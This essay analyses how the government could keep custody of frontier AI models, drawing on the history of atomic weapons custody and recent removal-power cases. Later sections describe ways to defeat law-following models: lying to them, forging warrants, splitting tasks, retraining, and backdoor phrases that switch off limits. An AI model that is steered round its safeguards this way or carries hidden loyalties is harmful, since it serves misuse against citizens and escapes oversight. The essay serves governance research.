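
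### Strategy, will or design?

Wellerstein suggests that civilian custody ended through three causes that reinforced one another: the Cold War became more dangerous, later commissioners fought less hard to keep custody, and engineers tied the bombs more closely to the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. He finds no single decision that ended it.

Good evidence supports the strategic explanation. As Wainstein points out, Kyes made the same arguments in 1953 that Forrestal had made five years earlier. Truman had refused Forrestal during the Berlin blockade, so a crisis alone had not been enough. By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, so a surprise nuclear attack was a real danger and a President might have less time to act.

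The commission did become less willing to resist. Lilienthal had defended custody because he believed that an agency's habits in its first years would decide its later power. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the commission's official history, describes a body that by 1952 had lost its unusual independence and was becoming an ordinary part of the executive branch. But tougher commissioners probably could not have kept the bombs for long, because although they could argue and delay, section 6 did not allow them to refuse a presidential order to hand the weapons over.

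Weapon design made separate custody easier at first and harder later. Early bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, so Truman could send the rest of the bomb abroad while civilians kept the capsule. Wainstein considers the capsule the key to how the custody dispute ended, because it let the government settle the question gradually. Later bombs had their nuclear material sealed inside. By the 1960s many warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, where waiting for a civilian to release them could have used up the few minutes available.

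Wellerstein warns against treating this as inevitable, since engineers could have designed weapons around civilian custody if the government had made it a priority. That seems right, and it makes design partly a result of the other causes. Presidents wanted to move the bombs because of the strategic pressure, and under the 1946 Act nobody could stop them.

### The committee that Presidents couldn't dismiss

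The 1946 Act also created a watchdog outside the executive branch, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts, and every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant reporting its work without waiting to be asked.

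As the bombs moved to the Defense Department, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which replaced the earlier law, required the department to keep the committee informed too. In 1958 Congress gave itself 60 days to block military nuclear agreements with allies by a resolution of both houses, a kind of veto that the Supreme Court has since ruled unconstitutional.

The committee had the most influence over bombs in Europe, where American weapons were kept ready for allied forces to use. The Pentagon maintained that an American guard still had custody of a bomb attached to an allied aircraft. Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, would accept this while the plane was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up".

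Late in 1960 Holifield led a group from the committee around the European bases. The group found that allied planes and missiles had been standing on alert with complete American warheads since July, under a decision NATO's commander had made in January. Nobody had told the committee before the arrangement took effect. In its report, the group accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to follow the intent of the law and questioned whether the guards really possessed the weapons. It recommended fitting coded locks to every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

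The report reached Washington as Kennedy was beginning to review nuclear policy. The Pentagon's own history concludes that the Defense Department had won the dispute over custody but was about to lose the one over control, and that the committee's report may have been decisive. This conclusion is persuasive because it comes from the department that lost.

The committee had no authority to keep any bomb where it was, and in Europe's case it learned the facts months late. But no President could dismiss its members, and it had a legal right to information whether or not the commission kept custody. The President also wanted to listen to it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, and the section of the 1954 Act that required the two agencies to inform it is listed as repealed in the current text.

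### Coded locks and the President's sole authority

The lock the committee recommended, called a permissive action link, is built into the weapon and prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in NATO Europe.

Before coded locks, guards protected a bomb mainly by keeping people away from it or withholding a part. Some missiles in Europe had a launch panel with two keys, one for an American officer and one for an officer of the host country, so only the American's key kept the ally from using the warhead. A coded lock let the armed forces possess a bomb without having the practical ability to use it. Soldiers could keep the bomb beside its aircraft, ready to load, but could not set it off until someone sent the code.

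Coded locks achieved much of what civilian custody was for, without the delay of moving bombs between agencies. They stop a rogue officer, an ally or a thief from using a bomb, but they don't restrain a President, because the codes come down the President's own chain of command.

The rule that only the President may order a nuclear attack also began as a restraint on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval. For three years nobody wrote down a general rule. In May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked who would decide whether to use the bomb, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might. The National Security Council answered in September with a secret paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the President. Wellerstein calls it the first official document to establish sole presidential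 authority.

The military did not want anyone else involved in the decision either. In 1951 the council's staff drafted a procedure for the President to consult the Secretaries of State and Defense and the commission's chairman before using the bomb. The Joint Chiefs rejected it as a restriction on both the President's authority and their own.

The President's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons has had exceptions. Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use them in certain situations, including the air defence of the United States. Today the armed forces hold the finished weapons, and the President must authorise any use. Other officials may advise, and officers check that an order is genuine, but no law requires a second person to agree with it.

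Between 1946 and 1967 the argument was always about how far to trust soldiers. The law insulated the bombs from the military but not from the President, and civilian custody, NSC-30 and the coded locks all helped keep the decision to use them in his hands. A supporter of the custody board can cite the commission to show that Congress once put a separate body in charge of storing a decisive weapon, and that this body could make a President stop and reconsider, but the commission is not a precedent for a custodian with the right to refuse him.

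### Where the comparison with AI fails

If the armed forces build an AI model into defences that must react within seconds, commanders will probably say, as Kyes did, that a separate custodian slows them down. They may be right, and each exception to separate custody will probably look reasonable when someone asks for it.

The comparison is much weaker on ownership. The government had built the atomic bomb itself in a secret wartime project, so the 1946 Act mostly moved public property from the army to a new public body. The few private owners of fissionable material received compensation. Today's frontier models belong to private companies. To copy the Act, Congress would have to buy the models or seize them and compensate their owners, and the government would then be responsible for products that hospitals and software firms use every day.

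The bombs' transfer was slow partly because they were separate objects. When nine went to Guam, the commission still had more than 400, and Presidents, commissioners and members of Congress had years to notice and debate the trend. The first complete copy of a model's weights to leave the vault carries the whole capability, so a custodian could lose in one delivery what the commission lost over sixteen years.

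Requiring the President to approve each use, as with nuclear weapons, would not work for a model in regular use. The United States has used atomic bombs in war only twice, in August 1945, and a President can reasonably keep such a rare decision. But a government might put thousands of questions to a model in an hour. No President could approve each one, so whoever wrote the standing permissions would in practice decide how the model was used. Presidential approval might still suit a few exceptional uses, such as an attack on another country's power grid.

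The largest difference is that a President could use a frontier AI system, but not an atomic bomb, to search political opponents' private messages or help win an election. Truman had no domestic use for the bombs that Lilienthal was guarding, and he said repeatedly that he never wanted to use one again. The commission therefore never received the kind of order that the custody board is meant to refuse, so its history can't show whether five civilians would have refused one.

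## What kinds of insulation remain possible?

Under *Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss the custody board's members for refusing an order. Congress could still make them hard to replace, forbid particular uses of the model, or involve judges, private companies or others whom the President cannot dismiss. Engineers could divide the keys or train the model itself to refuse. A good design would block use of the model to search political opponents' private messages without long delaying its use to defend the power grid.

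### Procedure in place of tenure

The simplest substitute for job protection is a rule about how many members must agree. The Congressional Research Service lists supermajority votes and quorums, which stop a board from acting when too few members are present, among the options left to Congress after *Slaughter*. If the five-member custody board needs four votes to open the vault, the President's party can't open it alone, because no more than three members may come from one party.

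Requiring four votes on a five-member board limits what a President gains by firing members. If two members refuse to allow a search of opponents' messages, the President can dismiss both, but the remaining three can't approve the search until the Senate confirms a replacement. The statute that lets Presidents fill vacancies with temporary officials excludes the members of most such boards, and the Senate can prevent recess appointments by holding brief formal sessions. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the three loyal members would be enough.

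A President whose party controls the Senate can defeat this design by waiting for board seats to open and filling them with allies. Party-balance rules are a weak safeguard, because the President could nominate a friendly independent or a member of the other party who agrees with the White House on everything that matters. The President could act even faster by ignoring the board and ordering the chief engineer to open the vault, which would work unless the lock required four members' credentials.

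The rule also obstructs legitimate use. The Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes for most major decisions. It often deadlocks, and it lost its quorum in 2025 after the President dismissed one member and others left. The board that hears civil servants' appeals had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. A custodian without a quorum couldn't lawfully authorize use of an AI system during an attack on the power grid. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Congress could reduce this danger by letting any two members approve a purely defensive use for a few days.

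The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. But those procedures mostly govern how agencies make regulations and hear cases. A judge could see a four-vote rule written to keep a President away from one asset as a substitute for removal protection, since members who wanted to obey the President would be unable to. Courts would probably uphold the rule for ordinary licensing decisions, but its survival would be much more doubtful if it kept the armed forces from using the model.

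### Limits on use, notice and money

Congress can also forbid particular uses by statute, whoever has custody. It could ban using the model to search Americans' messages without a warrant or to help a candidate. *Little* and *Hamdan* would support a custodian who refused a forbidden request. A statute protects only against misuse that Congress foresaw, and it depends on a custodian who will risk dismissal to obey it.

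Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress may not keep a vote for itself on each request. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision, and the House of Representatives did so in December 1975 without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President, who may veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions.

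A law that let the intelligence committees veto the release of model weights would therefore fail. Congress could pass a new statute to block a release, but the President could veto it. In 2019, for example, the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the usual congressional review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions to stop the sales, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

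Requiring notice is legally safer than a legislative veto, because the Court in *Chadha* distinguished vetoes from laws that make the government report a decision and wait before carrying it out. Congress could require the custodian to tell certain members of Congress 30 days before copying the weights to a new site. A month would be too long to wait when defending the power grid, so the custodian would need to report that use afterwards. Members who learned of an improper plan could hold hearings, go to court or talk to the press, though much of the evidence would be secret.

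Presidents have ignored notice requirements. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners held at Guantánamo for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. It argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life. Congress had also barred the Defense Department from spending money on a transfer without that notice. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the department had broken the spending law too, but by then the prisoners were in Qatar.

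Control of spending still gives Congress some influence over government AI. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress fund government AI agents only if agencies first prove, by a test Congress specifies, that the agents will obey the law. Such conditions work best on purchases. Once an agency has paid for the computers and the model, a thousand more questions cost very little and may leave no trace in the accounts, so a ban on spending money to search political opponents' messages would be hard to police.

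Reporting duties and limits on domestic use are among the designs least open to constitutional challenge, unlike limits on defence during an attack.

### Approval by a judge

No President can dismiss a federal judge, so Congress could require a judge's approval before anyone uses the model for certain purposes. It did this for spying inside the United States in 1978, when it created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court after Senate investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied for decades on civil-rights leaders and other Americans. The Chief Justice chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts for terms of up to seven years. Government lawyers apply in secret, usually unopposed, and for a traditional surveillance order they must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the Attorney General can begin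 surveillance at once and apply within seven days.

Under a similar system, the White House team would have to tell a judge whose messages it wanted to search and why. A judge who knew the truth would reject a request to read political opponents' messages. The team wouldn't need approval to repair the power grid's software, because that doesn't involve searching anyone's messages.

The surveillance court's record gives some reason for doubt. From 1979 to 2012 it received nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. Its defenders reply that lawyers withdraw weak applications and judges get many others changed. The presiding judge reported that this happened to about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013. But a judge who hears only one side depends on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications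 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An AI court could depend less on the applicant's honesty if the custodian sent it a log of the exact questions put to the model.

From October 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's orders. The public learned of it only in December 2005. The Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly authorised the programme, and that a statute could not constitutionally prevent it anyway. The NSA could bypass the court because interception was technically possible without the court's approval. If the vault opened only for a request carrying the court's digital signature, officials who wanted to avoid the judges would also have to break into it.

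The design has strong constitutional support for searches of Americans. In 1972 the Supreme Court held without dissent that the government needs a warrant for electronic surveillance of domestic groups, even when the President says national security is at stake. The support is weaker for foreign operations, because federal judges may decide only legal cases. In 1793 the justices refused even to answer George Washington's written questions about treaties. Whether to break into a foreign port's computers is a military judgment, and nearly every objection to the custody board would also apply to a court that made it.

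### Custody outside the government

Leaving the weights with the company that built them also means the President cannot fire the custodian. Law professor Gadinis (2026) draws on *Slaughter* in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* to argue that any new federal AI agency would ultimately answer to an official whom the President can fire, so independent oversight has to come from outside the government.

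The most discussed proposal copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body funded by stockbrokers that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a similar body, funded by the AI industry, in which independent technical experts would review AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

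Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, offers the most detailed plan for an insulated body. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate for the board would need majority support from each group, which would make it harder for companies to capture the board. The body would test models and audit developers, but developers would keep their own weights.

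The plan's weakness is its supervising agency, which Thomas accepts would be under the President's political control. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules can't bind anyone until the government approves them, and some courts have indicated that the government must also be able to edit them. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the private body's response was inadequate. If such a body held a model's keys, a President could tell the supervisor to write a rule giving a White House team access. Thomas would require the supervisor to take public comment, give reasons and face court review. Such a rule would still be possible, but a plan to search opponents' messages is unlikely to survive public comment.

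Some lawyers think the arrangement is unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that anyone who enforces federal law must be appointed through the process the Constitution sets out, and that nobody at FINRA is. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, is making this argument in a pending case. The courts have so far let FINRA continue, but they have become warier. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the government had reviewed the decision. By the same reasoning, a private custodian might have to wait for review by an official whom the President can fire before cutting off a company's access to its own model.

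Calling a custodian private wouldn't by itself insulate it from presidential control. Congress labelled the auditing board in *Free Enterprise Fund* a private non-profit corporation, but the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government because federal officials appointed its members. A custodian modelled on the Federal Reserve would have the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve combines a public board with 12 regional banks whose shareholders are private banks, and AI companies could similarly own a vault jointly under a public board. But *Cook* protects the Federal Reserve's governors because of the history of central banking, which an AI vault doesn't share.

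Gadinis avoids most of these objections by proposing a body that would need little government power. It would be patterned on the international accounting board, whose members took full-time, independent posts in 2001. Since 2009, public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but have had no other power over it, yet more than 140 jurisdictions require its standards. The AI body would write safety standards, and auditors would check whether laboratories followed them. However, it couldn't prevent a President from using an AI model.

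A company could also deposit one of its keys with a non-profit trust by private contract. The trust would exercise no federal power, so the appointments objection wouldn't apply. But the arrangement would be easy to undo, because a company under pressure from the White House could agree to change the contract. Gadinis is sceptical of relying on charters, pointing out that OpenAI's non-profit board was meant to check the chief executive and collapsed when it tried.

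So far the government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the White House instead announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised working with AI companies over regulating them. In early December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord isn't binding, so each company would decide how much weight to give an auditor's objection.

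### Splitting the keys

A law can require several people to agree, but cryptography can make it physically necessary. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret key is a number *s*, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. A computer picks random numbers *a* and *b*, which define the curve *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², and gives each person one point on it. Three points fix the curve, and its height at *x* = 0 is the key. Two points fit a different curve for every possible value of *s*, so two people who combine their shares learn nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

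Whoever runs the computer that rebuilds the key can keep a copy. More recent methods avoid this by letting each holder contribute part of a digital signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. The vault's hardware then releases the weights, or accepts a change to the model, only if the signature is complete. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, has used a simpler arrangement since 2010. At each of its two sites, at least three of seven appointed volunteers must take part before anyone can use its master key.

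Split keys protect very well against a thief, a rogue engineer or a single corrupt board member, but their protection against a President depends on who holds the shares. If any *k* of *n* shares can unlock the system, at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders must refuse in order to block its misuse. When three of five shares are required, three holders must refuse. If the President can dismiss three holders and have their successors receive working shares, splitting the key gives no protection against him or her. If four shares are required, two holders can block misuse, but two who are stubborn, ill or out of reach can also prevent the system from being used to defend the power grid.

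Congress can't solve this by holding a share itself. In 1986 it handed Washington's two main airports to a regional authority, on condition that nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1991, reasoning that Congress had either exercised executive power or legislated without following the procedure *Chadha* requires. A key-holder who answers to Congress would have much the same power over a model. A judge could hold a share for searches that need a warrant, but probably not for military operations.

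That leaves the company as the most useful holder outside the President's control. If every release needs the company's share as well as two from the government, the President must persuade the company or find a lawful way to compel it, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. This lock would need a code from outside the President's chain of command, unlike the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

Whether a share is lawful depends on what it lets its holder do, not on the mathematics behind it. A share that lets an outsider block a military operation is as legally vulnerable as the custody board's veto. Congress has a stronger case for requiring several signatures to copy the weights or retrain the model. Few emergencies require either within minutes, and the rule would make it much harder for one person to give the model a hidden loyalty.

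### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI agents replace the people who once refused improper orders, engineers could try to make the agents refuse them too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) illustrates the need with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing a close election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, disguising the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

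A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey Palmer and could go to prison for obeying, but nobody can imprison a model. O'Keefe et al. use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys its user without regard to the law. They want Congress to give AI agents legal duties, though not necessarily rights, and to require agents in sensitive government work to refuse to break a core set of laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee has an independent duty to obey the law whatever the employer wants.

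O'Keefe et al. prefer that these limits come from law rather than the developer's own ethics, because elected legislatures make law and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This partly answers the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic was imposing a private company's values on the armed forces, since Congress would choose the limits and every supplier would have to build them in.

O'Keefe et al. argue that punishing offenders afterwards wouldn't be enough, because legal immunities shield much of the government from lawsuits. They propose that agencies test AI agents before using them, and they raise the possibility of chips that run only certified agents. Congress could then require the government to use those chips. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* likewise treats it as especially important that government-controlled agents refuse to break the law in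 the first place.

A well-trained model would probably refuse a plain request to search opponents' messages without a warrant. It would offer less protection against a President who lied to it. The White House team could say that the targets were foreign agents, attach a forged warrant, or split the search into small tasks that each looked innocent. The team could also retrain the model if it had the weights, so this design depends on someone else controlling changes to the model. Even without interference, as O'Keefe et al. acknowledge, current training methods don't guarantee that an advanced agent will follow any given set of rules. A developer might also have left a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the model's limits.

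A model that always obeys the law may still do great harm, because people wrote the law with human abilities in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale, and that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a model. For example, an analyst may lawfully read a critic's public posts, and a model might not break any law by reading every critic's posts and ranking the critics' weaknesses.

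Someone also has to decide what the law means when it is unclear. An agent that relied on its own reasoning might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe et al. find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, but many questions about presidential power never reach a court. If agents followed the latest ruling, a single trial judge could change every agent's behavior overnight.

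The constitutional doubt concerns the President's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. A model trained to defer to opinions like that office's 2002 advice on torture would offer little protection, but one trained to ignore them would put its own or its developer's interpretation above the President's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good arguments that Congress may still require law-following agents, but they want to make those arguments as strong as possible before they reach the current Supreme Court. The requirement would be easiest to defend if it covered only clear prohibitions, such as those on murder and searches without a warrant, because a President has no authority to order those crimes.

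### A board that judges only safety

Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these ideas in a plan for a government-run project to build AI as capable as people at all mental tasks. A civilian board of technical experts would vote on whether each step was safe enough to take. The President could appoint its members much like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but the new board's votes would bind the project, unlike that body's recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the closest analogy for this authority is perhaps the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding safety policies for reactors.

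Engineers would have to present a safety case before training began, after its first stage, and before anyone in the project used the finished model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. Engineers would have to present another before giving the model access to new data, systems or computing power. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, but a simple majority could make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as changing a reporting rule.

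Stopping would be far easier than proceeding. Any member of the technical staff could have a designated colleague halt a training run at once, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The President could order a halt alone, for instance during a diplomatic crisis, but the order would go to the same designated person because the data centres would have no outside connection. The board would decide whether to resume after a pause started by staff, and Hastings-Woodhouse lists resumption among the decisions that might need a supermajority. The plan doesn't specify whether a President could lift a pause over the board's objection.

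Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, so it would have no say in how the government used the model against other countries. The limit is partly meant to avoid concentrating too much power in the board's members. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between technical safety and other matters is blurred. Fear of falling behind a rival, for example, could change how much risk the members accept.

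This limit makes the safety board easier to defend, but it leaves out the misuse that the custody board is meant to prevent. Connecting the model to a store of private messages would count as access to new data, so the safety board would have to vote on it. Members could consider whether the model might escape or malfunction, but the President's wish to spy on opponents wouldn't be a proper reason to refuse. They might be tempted to present a moral objection as a technical one, and doing so would damage trust in their real safety findings.

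Hastings-Woodhouse published the plan nine months before *Slaughter*. A President could now probably dismiss the board's members at will, because they would control an executive project. The supermajority rule might still work without removal protection, for the same reason it might on the custody board. The President's power to halt raises no such problem, because the project belongs to the executive branch. But a President could misuse that power, perhaps by shutting the model down just as auditors began to examine it.

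### Is it easier to defend stopping than withholding?

The ratings of legal risk in this table are estimates, because no court has ruled on any of these designs for an AI model.

| Design | What it blocks best | How a President could defeat it | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority and quorum rules | Sudden misuse by one party | Get a friendly Senate to confirm new members | Moderate; high for military use |
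| Limits on use, notice, spending conditions | Misuse that Congress foresaw | Ignore them in secret or claim an emergency | Low at home; higher during an attack |
| Approval by a judge | Searches of Americans | Mislead the judge or bypass the court | Low for searches; high for military targets |
| Private custody | Direct orders to the custodian | Put pressure on the company or use the supervising agency | Low for a company's own model; high for a private regulator |
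| Split keys | Theft and lone insiders | Replace enough of the holders | Low for copying and retraining; high for an outsider's military veto |
| Law-following models | Plainly illegal orders | Retrain the model, lie to it or use another | Uncertain; lowest for clear crimes |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board | Unsafe training and deployment | Replace the board or call the use strategic | High for protected members; moderate for the voting rules |

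Most of the high ratings come from requiring the President to get the custodian's consent before using the model for defence or war. A custodian might instead have only the power to interrupt, in which case the President's order goes ahead unless the custodian acts to stop it.

AI companies already disagree on a similar question about releasing their own models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's proposal would require government evaluators to examine a new model but would not let them block it, and the company could release the model if the evaluators missed a deadline. Anthropic proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's version restrains companies only if the evaluators have enough staff to keep up. An official with the power to stop a President from using a model would also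 need enough staff to keep up, and would have less time.

A custodian's power to halt an operation is probably easier to defend in court if the halt is brief and the President can overrule it. Suppose the President's orders took effect unless the custodian objected and gave a reason. An objection would suspend the operation for 24 hours, after which it would resume if the President confirmed the order in writing and sent a copy to Congress. The President would keep command despite the delay, and voters would know whom to blame. Congress could add that dismissing the custodian doesn't end the suspension. But 24 hours may be too long during an attack on the power grid, so the law would need an exception for immediate defence, which a President could abuse.

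The legal advantage disappears if the pause has no end and only the custodian can lift it. Hastings-Woodhouse's board comes close to this, since a training run it has stopped may need a supermajority to restart, which in practice lets the board withhold the system.

Stopping also comes too late for some kinds of misuse. A team could copy the weights or search thousands of private messages before the custodian noticed, and a hidden loyalty trained into a model might go undetected for years. Copying, retraining and searches of Americans therefore have to require approval in advance. Congress also has its best legal arguments for imposing that requirement on these uses, because judges already issue warrants for searches, and rules about copying and altering a model resemble ordinary security rules for government property. For operations against a foreign state, a short pause is probably the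 most that a custodian could lawfully impose on a President.

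## What happens if a President orders the custodian to hand the system over?

Suppose the custody board exists, *Slaughter* applies to it, and the President orders it to give the armed forces unrestricted access to the model. The military would get permanent credentials, no limits on what it may ask the model, and a copy of the weights for a military data centre. The board's statute requires three members for a quorum and a majority vote for any release. It has no provision for emergencies or for who runs the board when seats are empty. Gaps like these are common. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) found that almost half of the 76 federal commissions it studied had no quorum or voting rules in their statutes.

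### Monday

Suppose the order arrives at 9 a.m. with an opinion from the President's lawyers that it is lawful. At 2 p.m. the board refuses by four votes to one, and at 6 p.m. the White House emails the four members to dismiss them.

The dismissals probably take effect at once. Lisa Cook was entitled to a hearing first, but the Supreme Court added in a footnote that without protection from removal, the end date of a term only limits how long an official can serve. If *Slaughter* voids the board's removal clause, its members also lose the right to a hearing.

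One member is left, two short of a quorum. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act might have let the President replace a single official in charge that evening, but it doesn't cover members of such boards, according to the GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*. On paper, nobody can open the vault until the Senate confirms two more members.

Insulating an agency may do little to stop a President from taking control of it, as events at two small foreign-aid agencies showed in 2025. *Can the President Appoint Principal Officers Without the Senate?* (O'Connell, 2025) describes how President Trump fired the whole board of one of them, the Inter-American Foundation, along with Sara Aviel, the chief executive the board had chosen. He then named Pete Marocco, an official, as an acting board member, although no statute provided for acting members. Marocco made himself chairman and then head of the agency.

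The President used the same method at the African Development Foundation. Its staff kept a team from the Department of Government Efficiency out of the building until the team came back with US Marshals. People disagreed about when the old board had lost its power, because the White House had apparently sent some of the dismissal emails to the wrong addresses.

The Office of Legal Counsel (2025) supplied the legal basis in an opinion of 14 March, which argued that the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out includes a power to name acting board members, at least where no statute forbids it. O'Connell replies that no court has accepted this, and that a President who empties a board and then fills it alone has bypassed the Senate.

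At seven on Monday evening, the White House names two acting members, who vote with the remaining member to grant access. At eight they arrive at the vault with marshals, who work for the Justice Department. The chief engineer has to decide in the lobby whether these people are legally the board.

If they aren't, the engineer may be safe from them. The trial judge in *Aviel v. Gor* held that only the foundation's board, not the President, could dismiss the chief executive it had appointed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. *Slaughter* has since put that rule in doubt. Other staff who refuse would have to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints. That board lost its quorum in March 2025, while the administration was removing thousands of employees. An appeals court had already ruled that employees couldn't go straight to court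 just because the board was unable to act. Anyone who refused would therefore need unusual courage and would have to be unusually sure of how the Vacancies Act applies.

If the engineer gives in, new credentials work within seconds, and copying the model takes a little longer. If the model has two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, the file is two terabytes, and an ordinary ten-gigabit data-centre connection moves it in about 27 minutes. By midnight, the military could have nearly everything the President ordered, though retraining the copy to stop refusing certain tasks might take hours or days more.

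### The weeks that follow

On Tuesday the dismissed members sue. Rulings since January 2025 give some idea of how long they would wait. The times below run from each official's dismissal.

| Official | Lower-court ruling for the official | Supreme Court's interim decision | Effect of that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board | About 5 weeks | About 16 weeks | Kept out of office |
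| Cathy Harris, Merit Systems Protection Board | About 3 weeks | About 14 weeks | Kept out of office |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | 4 months | 6 months | Kept out of office |
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | 15 days | 10 months | Stayed in office |
| Shira Perlmutter, Copyright Office | 4 months | 13 months | Stayed in office |

Wilcox and Harris won in the trial court, but the Supreme Court suspended both rulings in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). The majority thought the government risked more harm from letting a dismissed officer keep using executive power than the officer risked from being kept out. Justice Kagan answered in dissent that what mattered was the interest of Congress and the public in having the agency work as designed, not the officer's wish to keep a "nifty" job. Slaughter won her reinstatement order in July 2025, and the Court suspended it in September without explanation. By the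 time the Court ruled on her case, she had been out of office for most of 15 months.

The majority in *Wilcox* also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements, a concern that is more serious for a custodian. Harris had won her job back by early March. An appeals panel removed her again on 28 March, the full appeals court restored her in early April, and Chief Justice Roberts suspended her reinstatement on 9 April, the day the government asked. At the custody board, each such change would require cancelling one person's keys and issuing another's, which would create an opportunity for theft.

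Cook did better because her protection was still valid. The Court rejected the government's argument that judges can only award back pay after a wrongful dismissal, and held that they may keep an official in office while the case continues. It had already provisionally left her in place after 37 days. Her victory was limited because the President may try again if he first explains the evidence and gives her a deadline for a reply, which can be in writing.

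Perlmutter's case resembles Monday's events, even though the Library of Congress, where she works, formally belongs to the legislative branch. President Trump installed the Deputy Attorney General as acting Librarian, and the White House then emailed Perlmutter that her job was over. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Won't Immediately Let Trump Fire Copyright Office Head*, she says she was dismissed for advice she gave Congress in a report related to AI. She argued that the President had no authority to dismiss her or to appoint the acting Librarian as he did. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports that a trial judge refused to help her, but an appeals court restored her in what it called a "genuinely extraordinary situation". The Supreme Court let that stand on 30 June 2026 in two sentences and said it was not ruling on the merits,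 so its decision is not a sound basis for designing a custodian.

Still, her argument leads to the best lawsuit available after Monday, a challenge to the people who replaced the dismissed members. That challenge doesn't depend on removal protection, whereas the members will probably lose if they argue that the President couldn't fire them. A trial judge reinstated Aviel on 4 April 2025, less than six weeks after her dismissal, and voided everything Marocco had decided at her agency. In June, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling in *Aviel v. Gor*. Judge Katsas concurred, although he voted three months later to let the President remove Cook, so sympathy for independent agencies can't explain the result.

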